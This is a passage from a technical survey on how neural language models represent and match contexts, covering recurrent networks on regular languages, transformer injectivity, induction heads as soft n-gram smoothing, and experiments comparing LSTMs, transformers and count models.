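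Wang does not prove the second condition, that the encoder is suitably smooth, but assumes that each position's vector is a smooth function of the vectors in its context. An encoder could then approach the right vectors by applying one block of layers repeatedly. In the simulation, applying a one-layer block twice instead of once reduced the error from 0.144 to 0.119, but further repetitions did not help. A two-layer block applied once had an error of 0.074. It is easiest to check whether a trained encoder groups new contexts by their continuations when the correct grouping is known.

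### Networks trained on regular languages

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Two states are enough for the language of strings with an even number of a's, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". The strings "abba" and "b" have little in common, but both lead to the "even" state. In the smallest automaton for a language, two strings lead to the same state exactly when every possible continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both, so the states group contexts by which continuations are accepted.

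Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a gated design similar to the LSTM) on 59 such languages. Most of the languages came from randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. Some of the languages' automata gave one of several outputs in each state instead of just accepting or rejecting. Each network trained on 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols and learned to predict the automaton's output rather than the next token. Muškardin and colleagues kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate and collected about 10,000 hidden states from each, using separate strings.

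The researchers looked for the automaton's states using linear classifiers and clustering programs. The classifiers, which draw flat boundaries between groups of vectors, were trained with the correct states, while the clustering programs used only the vectors. A result counted as perfect if no group contained vectors from more than one state.

| Method | Uses the correct states | Perfect results |
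|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 91% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 74% |
| k-means, with 8 clusters per automaton state | No | 58% |
| Mean shift, with its narrowest setting | No | 99% |

The 99% for mean shift means little, because the program sometimes made up to about 1,500 clusters out of some 2,500 vectors, and tiny clusters are easy to keep pure. The classifiers' results are also weaker evidence than they look, because flat boundaries can separate the states even if vectors on the same side of a boundary are far apart. The 58% for k-means is the most direct evidence that contexts with the same continuations had nearby vectors. Where k-means was not perfect, it usually mixed few states. The average was 0.018 on a scale from 0 for pure clusters to 1 for evenly mixed ones, but the worst network scored 0.67.

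How cleanly the states separated depended on the type of network. Both classifiers perfectly separated the states of 88% of the GRUs. Simple recurrent networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and has no upper limit, had the most mixed clusters on average. In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues followed, clusters became purer as the networks became more accurate, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. Training therefore strengthened the grouping beyond the similarity that an untrained recurrent network already has.

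The starting weights also mattered. In another experiment, Muškardin and colleagues built networks by hand to imitate an automaton, added noise to the weights and then trained them. Of the 95 networks that reached full accuracy, 90 had hidden vectors that k-means clustered perfectly with 8 clusters per automaton state.

Even successful networks generally had several clusters for each automaton state. A hand-built network has one cluster for each combination of state and last symbol, so contexts with identical continuations fall in different clusters if their last symbols differ. Trained networks may do something similar, since recurrent networks tend to keep contexts with the same ending together from the start. The output layer does little to prevent this, because with only two possible answers it depends on a single direction in the vector space, and the clusters can differ in all the others.

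A network can have more clusters than the smallest automaton has states and still make no errors. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added noise during training, which pushed the values of the active hidden units close to −1 or 1. For one language, a network's hidden states formed eight compact clusters, and merging the equivalent ones gave the five states of the smallest automaton. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández pushed the hidden state out of its cluster, it returned to the right clusters within a few symbols. The networks were trained on strings of at most 100 symbols but remained fully accurate on strings of a million.

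Longer training can also reduce the number of distinct states. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) recovered correct automata from simple recurrent networks for all seven languages in a standard benchmark. Their program starts with a separate state for every prefix, then merges two states if the network gives the same output for both and the cosine between their hidden vectors is high enough. The method worked better when training continued after the network had stopped making mistakes, because this compressed the hidden states. The result resembles the collapse in Zhao and colleagues' theory, where directions keep changing after the predictions are right, although the task and the networks are different.

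### What the network must keep apart

An automaton puts two contexts in the same state only if they have all the same possible continuations. The `i` and `j` headers therefore belong in different states, because the same token comes next after both but the code that follows uses different index variables.

This creates a problem for a simple recurrent network, because its hidden state is both the output layer's input and the only information the network carries forward. Suppose the output vectors span the hidden-state space. If the two headers then gave exactly the same next-token distribution, their hidden states would have to be identical, and the network would lose the name of the loop variable.

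The network can avoid this because almost equal distributions are good enough. Suppose the output vectors are (10, 0) for the brace, (0, 1) for `i` and (0, −1) for `j`, and the headers' vectors are (1, 1) for the `i` loop and (1, −1) for the `j` loop. The headers' vectors are at right angles, yet both give the brace a probability of 0.9999. In the `i` loop, `i` gets 0.00012 and `j` gets 0.00002, and in the `j` loop these two probabilities are swapped. The network has stored the name in differences that have almost no effect on its cross-entropy at this point. An LSTM can also keep the name in its cell while the output gate hides it, and a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens.

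In transformers, two different contexts practically never get exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this holds with probability 1 for randomly chosen starting weights and after any finite number of gradient-descent steps of ordinary size. They treat the distance between two contexts' vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that it equals its power series around every point, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights make an attention layer pick out the first token at which the contexts differ. Random starting weights have probability zero of being in a set of volume zero, and the paper shows that training steps do not move them into it.

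The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. It fails, for example, if somebody deliberately gives two tokens the same word vector. To test it on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 texts with one another, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found no two with the same last-token vector. The smallest distance between two of these vectors in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest vectors and added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no match. They also reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens from the hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small without an error, although this used the vectors at every position, not just the last.

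So a transformer never completely erases the difference between `i` and `j`. But the theorem applies to untrained transformers too, and a difference can be too small to be useful. If two final vectors are 0.001 apart and no output vector is longer than 5, no log-probability can differ by more than 0.01. To predict the index variable, the network has to learn to make the difference large enough after `a[`. The theorem is compatible with subspace collapse because training approaches that limit but does not reach it in a finite number of steps. Even at that limit, two vectors can point in the same direction and have different lengths.

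### Similar predictions from dissimilar vectors

A network's predictions also don't fully determine its vectors. Nielsen and colleagues compared two models on the same inputs, rather than two contexts in one model. If both models make exactly the same predictions and their vectors cover every direction, one invertible table of weights converts all of the first model's context vectors into the second's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed when the predictions are only nearly the same.

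The proof uses two models. In the first, each context vector points closer to the output vector of its most likely token than to any other output vector. With two numbers per vector, the output vectors can be arranged around a circle, with the context vectors in clusters beside them. The second model has the same clusters in a different order. Lengthening the output vectors raises the probability that both models give to each context's most likely token, so their predictions converge, while the context vectors do not change.

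| Length of the output vectors | Divergence between the models' predictions | Average correlation between their context vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The correlation here would be 1 if a linear conversion existed between the two models' vectors. The divergence falls almost to zero because it weights each token's difference in log-probability by the token's probability, and the two models differ mostly on tokens to which both assign very low probability. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between predictions, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary, and prove that a small value does guarantee similar vectors.

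Something like this happened in practice with image classifiers trained with two numbers per vector. Two of them had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but in one the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. Despite the similar losses, the divergence between their predictions was above 1.1, so they are not an example of nearly equal predictions. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar vectors, which suggests that the constructed case may be less typical of large models.

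In the construction, both models group contexts with the same most likely next token, but they differ in which clusters are neighbours. A model can therefore reach a low cross-entropy with more than one arrangement of the contexts, and the arrangement can matter for a new context that falls between two clusters.

Two models can make exactly the same predictions but differ in which contexts are closest together. Wang notes that multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix does not change the predictions if the output vectors change to compensate. For example, if three contexts are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second, at a distance of 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every context vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every output vector by 10, all scores stay the same. But the second context is now 10 away from the first,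 so the nearest neighbour is the third, which is still 2 away. Any method that looks up stored contexts by distance therefore depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

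## How transformers match a context against similar earlier text

A transformer's attention layers let it predict each new token directly from stored vectors for every token so far, whereas a recurrent network has only its current state.

### Attention over stored vectors

Like the newer recurrent layers, an attention layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q at every position. It compares the query at position t with the key of every position s up to t, and uses a softmax to turn the inner products into weights:

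aₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ)

outputₜ = Σₛ aₛ vₛ

The exponential favours the best matches. If one earlier key has an inner product of 10 with the query and 1,000 others have an inner product of 1, the best match gets 89% of the weight. In the simplest recurrent layer, which weights each value in proportion to the inner product itself, it would get 1%.

An attention layer has several heads, each with its own tables for computing keys, values and queries, so it can make several comparisons at once. It adds the results to the vector at the current position and passes the sum on. After the last layer, the vector at the last position is the context vector.

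A fixed-size state limits how much text a model can repeat. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so after reading a string, the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs. With a vocabulary of D tokens there are Dᴸ strings of length L, so the model can copy at most a fraction 2ᵇ/Dᴸ of them correctly. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit and shows that a two-layer transformer can copy strings exponentially longer than its size.

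The limit is generous in practice, because 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but learning to use that capacity is harder. In Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth of the examples that the best fixed-state model needed. The transformers failed when a string contained long repeated stretches, as one would expect of models that find their place by matching the last few tokens.

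### The induction head

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit that matches the current context against similar earlier text. If the current token is A, an induction head attends to the token B that followed an earlier A and raises the probability that B comes next.

The circuit normally needs two layers. The induction head finds the token after an earlier A by comparing the current token with keys that encode the preceding token at each position. A first-layer key encodes only the token at its own position, so a head in an earlier layer first attends from each position to the previous one and copies that token's identity forward.

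Suppose the body of the `i` loop begins with `a[i] = b[`, and the model has to predict the second index:

| Token | `{` | `a` | `[` | `i` | `]` | `=` | `b` | `[` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the previous token | `)` | `{` | `a` | `[` | `i` | `]` | `=` | `b` |

The current token is `[`, and only the position of `i` holds a copy of `[`. If this match scores 6 and the other 21 positions in the loop score 0, `i` gets 403/424 = 95% of the head's attention. The same weights would select `j` in the `j` loop, so one rule covers every name.

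Predicting what follows the first `a[` in a loop is harder. If the file has no earlier `[`, the induction head has nothing to match. If an earlier loop contains `a[j]`, the head will make `j` more likely in the new `i` loop, which is the same mistake a back-off model makes. Olsson and colleagues found this kind of error in the opening of a Harry Potter book. As induction heads formed, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

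A head could avoid this mistake by matching roles, with a query that encodes "an index is due" and a key that encodes "current loop variable". Transformers do learn some such rules for variable names. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes a four-layer transformer that predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Each documented name follows the marker `:param`, so matching that marker alone doesn't identify the next name. The model has to find the last documented name in the function's definition and copy the name that follows it there. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had earlier traced this behaviour to a circuit of eight heads.

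Induction heads formed abruptly in Olsson and colleagues' models, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models began to benefit more from a longer context. The drop in cross-entropy between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from less than 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits. One-layer models showed no such change until Olsson and colleagues altered them so that each key also included part of the previous position's key. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from longer context. For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce this benefit was mainly correlational. Larger models do contain induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads put at least 0.3 of their attention, on average, on the token after an earlier match, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism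 for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

### Earlier text and training text

An induction head searches only the current document. If the `j` loop appears earlier in the same file, attention can read it directly. If it was in a training file, it can affect the prediction only through the weights, for example because training gave the two loops similar context vectors.

A model can use similarities learned in training or evidence from the current document without using both. Bengio and colleagues' network relied on the first, and a cache relies on the second. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics from the training text are useless.

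Learned similarity can influence which earlier passages a transformer uses, because training produces the tables that determine which keys match which queries. If these tables give `i` and `j` similar keys, a head can match a loop over one with a loop over the other.

### Soft matching as smoothing

An induction head that matches one token works much like a 2-gram model with counts from the current document. Matching more tokens gives better evidence but fewer matches, so counts become sparse, as they do in n-gram models. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads that match the last k tokens, for any k. Exact matching still has nothing to count if those k tokens have not appeared together earlier in the document.

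D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, analyse what happens when the matching is less strict. In their setting, the next token depends on the last k tokens, and each text has its own randomly drawn probabilities. The model therefore has to estimate them from the text itself. For each earlier position s, let mₛ be the number of places at which the k tokens before s agree with the last k tokens of the current context. The circuit then gives a token v the probability

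P(v) = Σₛ 1[xₛ=v] exp(β mₛ) / Σₛ exp(β mₛ),

where xₛ is the token at position s, so the upper sum includes only positions that hold v. The number β determines how much more a close match counts than a loose one. (The full version has a separate β for each of the k places.)

Suppose k is 14 and the model has just read the `i` header. The `j` loop and the call `f(n--);` appear earlier in the file. The `j` header matches the current context at ten places, while the text before the semicolon matches only at `--` and `)`. With β = 1, the brace after the `j` header gets e⁸ (about 3,000) times as much weight as the semicolon. A back-off model with counts from the same file would weight the two equally, because the text before each matches the end of the `i` header for exactly two tokens.

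The formula also includes every pattern with gaps. If γ = exp(β) − 1, then exp(β m) = (1 + γ)ᵐ. For two matching places this equals 1 + 2γ + γ², where 1 corresponds to neither place, 2γ to each place alone and γ² to both together. With more matches, the expansion has a term for every subset of the matching places. D'Angelo and colleagues use this to rewrite the circuit as a mixture of 2ᵏ count models, one for each set of places. For the loop header, these are the 16,384 patterns a skipping model would have to select from. The attention head combines them without listing them.

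Classical Jelinek–Mercer smoothing also mixes n-gram models of different lengths, but with fixed weights and without gaps. In the transformer's mixture, the weights depend on how many matches the text contains. The longest pattern gets much of the weight if the full context has occurred before, and otherwise gets none. As β increases, the mixture comes closer to using only the closest matches, much like Katz's back-off. It has no equivalent of Kneser-Ney's continuation counts.

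The choice of β affects the prediction of the index variable. Suppose the file contains one earlier `i` loop and three `j` loops, each with its own variable after `a[`, and consider only those four positions. With k = 6, the `i` loop matches at six places and each `j` loop at five. The formula gives `i` a probability of 0.48 if β = 1, 0.71 if β = 2 and 0.98 if β = 5. If the file contains only `j` loops, `j` gets all the weight at these positions whatever β is.

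Many models also place a special marker at the start of every text. Attention to this marker can have the same effect as adding a small constant α to every token's count. If β is very large, the probability becomes

P(v) = (C(c v) + α) / (C(c) + αV).

For example, suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, α is 1 and a context has occurred three times. A token that followed it twice gets a probability of 3/8, and one that never followed it gets 1/8.

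D'Angelo and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand to prove that it can compute these estimates. In the first layer, k heads each copy the token from a fixed distance back. In the second layer, a single head compares the contexts. The proof uses a simplified transformer and does not show that training would produce these weights.

To test that, they trained two-layer transformers, including a standard one, on sequences with five different tokens and k = 2. There are 25 possible contexts, so each occurs only two or three times in a 64-token sequence. In one task, the next-token probabilities after different contexts were unrelated. The trained models came close to the best possible predictions. They did this either by spreading their attention over partial matches or, if they had a start marker, by attending to it and to exact matches.

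In the other task, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations. The trained models used partial matches even when they had a start marker, and they outperformed smoothing with any fixed constant. A hand-built model with only two adjustable numbers, one β for each context position, did equally well. Training gave the more recent token the larger β, so a shared final token counted for more than a shared earlier one, as in back-off.

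Training can reach such solutions in sudden steps separated by long plateaus, as it did for transformers learning a similar task in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024). Both papers used artificial sequences, in which the only thing to learn is a rule about exact tokens.

### Copying a meaning

In natural text, a useful earlier passage may be worded differently from the current one. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also complete patterns when the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some heads copy exact tokens while separate heads copy the meanings of whole words. Removing the heads that copy meanings impaired translation and synonym prediction, but not the copying of nonsense.

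When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 of the exact-token heads from Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. When they removed 32 from Llama-3-8B, it rewrote a Python `for` loop as an equivalent one-line expression. It still used the right variable names, so it did not need those heads to copy them.

These results are more about what the heads copy than how they find it. The test that identified the meaning-copying heads put the same random tokens before both occurrences of a word, so the heads could always use an exact match.

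### Adding n-gram heads

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues built such matching into models to test whether it improves predictions (*In-Context Language Learning*, 2024). They began with artificial languages generated by random automata with 4 to 12 states. Each test text contained 10 to 20 strings from a language that had not appeared in training, so the model had to learn the language from the text. Transformers did much better than recurrent networks, most of which did worse than simple n-gram counts unless they were trained on a great deal of data.

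In an eight-layer transformer, Akyürek and colleagues found two heads that copied previous tokens and a later head that attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. The later head appeared to match contexts only by these two tokens, not by the state of the automaton that generated the text.

They then added n-gram heads with a fixed attention pattern. Each head attends equally to all tokens that followed an exact match of the last one, two or three tokens, and training determines only how the model uses what the head retrieves. Adding all three kinds of head raised the accuracy of GLA, a recurrent model with gated linear attention, from 53% to 95% on the artificial languages. A transformer without the added heads reached 93%.

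Akyürek and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of natural text. The n-gram heads replaced two ordinary layers, which kept the models the same size.

| Model | Perplexity without n-gram heads | Perplexity with them | Reduction in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 0.10 |
| RetNet (recurrent) | 16.55 | 15.86 | 0.06 |
| GLA (recurrent) | 15.65 | 15.24 | 0.04 |

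The transformer's perplexity fell by 6.7%, the largest improvement of the three, even though a transformer can learn such heads by itself. The short training run may be the reason. Induction heads took 2.5 to 5 billion tokens to form in Olsson and colleagues' models, which would be a large part of a 7-billion-token run. Longer matches also helped. In GLA, heads that matched only one token reduced perplexity by 0.7%, compared with 2.6% for the full set.

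A longer run does not remove the benefit of a built-in copying mechanism. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They added a head that points to earlier positions and mixed its predictions with the ordinary ones:

P(v) = (1 − λ) P_ordinary(v) + λ P_copy(v)

The copy probability of v is the sum of the head's attention weights at all positions that hold v, and the model computes a new λ for each prediction. Unlike Akyürek and colleagues' heads, this head learns what to match. It lowered perplexity at every model size, and full-attention models with 1.7 billion parameters reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast. Predictions also improved for tokens that the model did not copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to a better training signal, because errors can reach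 the lower layers without passing through the ordinary output layer. The fall in perplexity therefore reflects more than the value of matching.

Adding artificial copying exercises to the training data has been less successful. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that this gave higher perplexity than training on natural text alone at every model size, although the gap shrank in larger models.

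### Where attention has the advantage

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared a transformer with four recurrent models of about 340 million parameters, all trained on 15 billion tokens. They tested how well each model predicted the second mention of a rare token, at least 512 tokens after the first. When the preceding token was the same both times, the recurrent models needed 0.75 to 1.23 more bits than the transformer. When it was different, they needed only 0.03 to 0.29 more. Attention therefore helped most when an exact match was available far back in the text.

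Such cases hardly affect the average. Godey and Artzi count about 60% of tokens in a large collection of web text as repeats of something in the preceding 4,000 tokens, but most repeats are easy to predict anyway. Only 1.7% of tokens there complete a rare pair that has already occurred in the context. The recurrent models needed 0.17 to 0.32 more bits for these, which adds at most about 0.005 bits to the average over all tokens. This helps to explain why Jelassi and colleagues found Pythia transformers much better than Mamba models at looking up numbers in a phone book, although the Mamba models had lower perplexity on ordinary text.

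Part of the gap comes from training rather than the size of the state. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single recurrent layer for recall, and it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 random pairs. They also changed the last fifth of a recurrent model's ordinary training by repeating sentences within the context and giving more weight to tokens that a long context makes easier to predict. With both changes, the model matched a normally trained transformer on distant repeats of rare pairs, but its other predictions became slightly worse.

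## Experiments on text that separate similarity from longer memory

On the Penn Treebank, an ordinary LSTM has a perplexity of 84 and a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model has a perplexity of 143, a difference of 0.77 bits per word. The LSTM can use a longer context and has also learned to treat similar contexts alike, so the two scores don't show how much each ability contributes. In 2017, Chelba and colleagues separated the two effects by giving an LSTM the same short window as an n-gram model.

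### An LSTM that sees only a few words

To predict each token, this LSTM starts from a blank state and reads only the previous n−1 words, so earlier words cannot affect the prediction. Chelba and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks, similar to Bengio and colleagues', on the same windows. The table gives the Treebank perplexities. In every column but the last, the models could use only words from the current sentence.

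| Model | 4 words (n = 5) | 8 words (n = 9) | 12 words (n = 13) | Whole sentence so far | All earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 143 | 143 | – | – | – |
| Feed-forward network | 127 | 125 | 125 | – | – |
| LSTM | 103 | 94 | 91 | 95 | 84 |

With eight words of context, the LSTM needs 0.60 fewer bits per word than the Kneser-Ney model. Both models are limited to those eight words, so a longer window can't explain the gap. Only 2% of the 9-grams in the test text also occur in the training text, so the Kneser-Ney model mostly falls back on much shorter contexts.

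How much of the original 0.77 bits comes from longer memory and how much from similarity depends on which we add first. If we first replace the 5-gram model with an LSTM that sees the same four words, we save 0.47 bits, and removing the limit on the LSTM's window saves another 0.29. But on this small text, more context only helps a model that can generalise from it. If we start by lengthening the count model's window from four words to eight, we save nothing, while giving the LSTM the same four extra words saves 0.13 bits.

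Most of the LSTM's gain from context beyond eight words comes from earlier sentences. When Chelba and colleagues reset its state at the start of every sentence, its perplexity was 95, about the same as with a window of eight words. Carrying the state across sentences lowered cross-entropy by 0.18 bits. They did not test a count model that could use earlier sentences. Adding a cache to a count model would probably have achieved part of that gain.

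The feed-forward network also learns word vectors, but with eight words it beats the Kneser-Ney model by only 0.19 bits, and the LSTM beats the feed-forward network by another 0.41. So in this experiment, how a network combined the word vectors mattered more than having them. Reading order also mattered. An LSTM that read the same eight words backwards had a perplexity of 102 instead of 94, probably because recurrent networks tend to give similar vectors to contexts that end alike, and reading backwards puts the oldest and least useful word last. The feed-forward result is not a limit on fixed-window networks in general, since Sun and Iyyer's much deeper version outperformed a transformer on contexts of fewer than 20 tokens.

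Chelba and colleagues also trained the networks on the full distribution of words that followed each context in the training text, instead of on one continuation at a time. This lowered the LSTM's perplexity from 106 to 103 with four words of context, but raised it from 93 to 94 with eight (n = 9). Most eight-word contexts probably occur only once, so the full distribution is usually just a single word. The LSTM's advantage at n = 9 must therefore come from what it learned from other contexts.

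The experiment lacks the untrained network that Tiňo and colleagues recommend as a control, so it is unclear how much of the 0.60 bits depends on training the LSTM's recurrent layers. However, an untrained network's vectors mostly capture shared endings, which Kneser-Ney smoothing already uses.

The unrestricted LSTM apparently learned to preserve useful information over longer stretches than its training signal covered, much as Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell did. Training normally splits the text into 35-word segments and passes errors back only within a segment, while the state carries over from one segment to the next. Shortening the segments to four words raised the LSTM's perplexity only from 84 to 88.

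### The same test with 800 times as much text

Learned similarity should matter most where counts are scarce, and the Treebank has only about a million words of training text. Chelba and colleagues repeated the experiment on the One Billion Word Benchmark, introduced in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013). The benchmark has about 800 million words of English training text and a vocabulary of 793,471. Its sentences are in random order, so earlier sentences don't help predict the next one.

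The 2017 paper gives a Kneser-Ney result only for n = 5, so by itself it can't show whether a count model would have improved as much as the LSTM did with longer windows. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) provides most of the missing comparison, with Kneser-Ney results up to n = 8 on the same benchmark.

| Model | n = 5 | n = 6 | n = 7 | n = 8 | n = 9 | n = 13 | Whole sentence so far |
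|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 67.6 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 62.9 | – | – | – |
| LSTM, one layer | 70 | – | – | – | 54 | 49 | 48 |
| LSTM, two layers | 68 | – | – | – | 51 | 46 | 43 |

With four words of context (n = 5), the Kneser-Ney model is slightly better than the one-layer LSTM and equal to the two-layer one. At n = 9, the one-layer LSTM is 0.32 bits better than the Kneser-Ney 5-gram model. About 0.10 bits of that difference come from the longer window alone, since the Kneser-Ney model improves by that much between n = 5 and n = 8. The other 0.22 bits are the LSTM's advantage over a count model with nearly the same window. The corresponding advantage for the two-layer LSTM is 0.30 bits.

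The missing ninth word hardly affects this estimate, since going from n = 7 to n = 8 improved the Kneser-Ney model by less than 0.01 bits. *Fast, Small and Exact* (2016), which describes a compressed index for Kneser-Ney models of unlimited length, also found that word-level perplexity on this benchmark levelled off at n = 10, partly because its program computed separate discounts only up to that length.

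With 800 million words, learned similarity brought no overall gain for four-word contexts but a substantial one for eight-word contexts. This is probably because the larger text contains enough examples of many four-word contexts but still very few of most eight-word ones.

The networks' size and training may also partly explain the tie at n = 5. They had only 128 numbers per word vector, and Chelba and colleagues did not tune the training settings for short windows. Adding a second layer lowered perplexity at every window length, so a larger network might have beaten the n-gram model at n = 5 too. The averages could also be equal because the network predicts better in rare contexts and worse in common ones.

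### Context lengths up to 32

Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with transformers in *What's in a Tree?*. They compared many kinds of model, each with exactly n−1 tokens of context, for values of n up to 32. They trained the models on 529 million tokens of TinyStories with a vocabulary of 8,192.

Their own model, the tree-gram, is a neural n-gram model that combines its context in stages. It multiplies the vectors of two neighbouring positions number by number and applies a table of weights to the result. Some positions move up to the next level without a partner. Each level has about half as many vectors as the one below, so a model with n = 32 needs only five levels. A second pass back down the tree produces the prediction. The number n fixes the tree-gram's reach, and d, the number of values in each vector, controls its capacity.

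| Model | Effect of a longer context |
|---|---|
| Infini-gram mixed with single-word frequencies | Improved up to n = 4, then got worse and levelled off |
| Infini-gram mixed with a feed-forward network | Levelled off at about n = 8 |
| Feed-forward network | Improved up to n = 16, worse at n = 32 |
| Tree-gram | Improved up to n = 32 |
| Deep transformers and Mamba | About equal to the tree-gram up to n = 8, better beyond |

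Das and colleagues ran ordinary smoothed count models only up to n = 8, where 60% of the n-grams occurred only once. At small n, the count models did as well as the tree-gram, just as count models had done as well as the LSTM at small n on the One Billion Word Benchmark.

An ideal predictor never gets worse with more context, since it can ignore the extra tokens. When a model does get worse, the cause is how it estimates its probabilities. Infini-gram and Katz smoothing both rely too much on long matches that occurred only once. The feed-forward network has separate weights for every position, so with 31 positions it has many more weights to learn from the same text.

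The deep transformers and the Mamba model agreed closely, and Das and colleagues take their cross-entropy as an estimate of the lowest achievable at each n. These networks had trained on about six times as many tokens as the tree-grams, counting repeated passes over the text. For a fairer comparison, Das and colleagues trained further transformers with 1 to 12 layers, matching each tree-gram's parameter count, context length and number of training steps. The tree-gram beat the shallow transformers up to about n = 8, while the deeper transformers beat it at longer contexts. The extra training therefore can't explain all of the deep networks' advantage. Depth may not explain all of it either, because transformers with fewer layers had to be wider to have the same number of parameters.

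The experiments with d show how much a model can improve without a longer context. With n fixed at 32, the models had only 31 tokens of context, so added capacity could only improve how they used those tokens. The tree-gram's cross-entropy kept falling as d rose from 64 to 1,024, which increased the model from 1 million to 140 million parameters. Shallow transformers stopped improving much sooner.

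The count models' early plateau on TinyStories is more striking because the stories are so simple that exact matches should be more common in them than in most writing. Das and colleagues also trained tree-grams on Wikipedia articles and educational web pages, using the same training settings as for TinyStories. They compared these tree-grams with deep networks and found similar results.

### How much text it takes to use a longer context

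A model with a long window may still be unable to use the most distant tokens in it, because the training text has too little evidence about them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) work out how quickly the usable part of the window should grow with the amount of training text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

They start from the correlation between tokens n positions apart. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the second comes n positions after the first with how often it would by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in this table falls with distance, roughly in proportion to n^(−β). An estimate of the table from P tokens of text also contains random error, proportional to 1/√P. Once the pattern is weaker than the error, the text no longer provides usable evidence about tokens at that distance. Setting the two equal gives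 the usable context length

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

The second ingredient is Hₙ, the lowest achievable cross-entropy with n tokens of context. (Cagnetta and colleagues count only the context in n, not the token to be predicted.) They assume that it approaches its limit H∞ in proportion to n^(−γ). If a model predicts as well as possible with n* tokens and gets nothing from the rest, the two formulas together give

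cross-entropy − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

Both exponents are properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured β by counting token pairs. They couldn't measure Hₙ for long contexts by counting, so they estimated γ from the losses of well-trained networks at each context length. They then checked the prediction against the losses of GPT-2-style transformers trained on different amounts of text.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
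|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Measured exponent (95% interval, first eight points) | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Increase in text needed to double n* | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |

The last row follows from the formula for n*, since doubling n* requires 2^(2β) times as much text. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths have the same shape once rescaled by the two exponents. After this rescaling, the measured curves almost exactly coincided, but for a Llama-style transformer on TinyStories they matched one another best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the value measured from the text.

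The formula for the loss also assumes that a model learns to use the tokens within n* quickly enough that its remaining errors there shrink faster than the overall loss. Similarity between contexts matters for this assumption. Cagnetta and colleagues found that it held for a transformer on TinyStories at every context length they tested, up to 12 tokens. They expect it to fail for n-gram models, shallow networks and other methods that need far more examples as the context gets longer.

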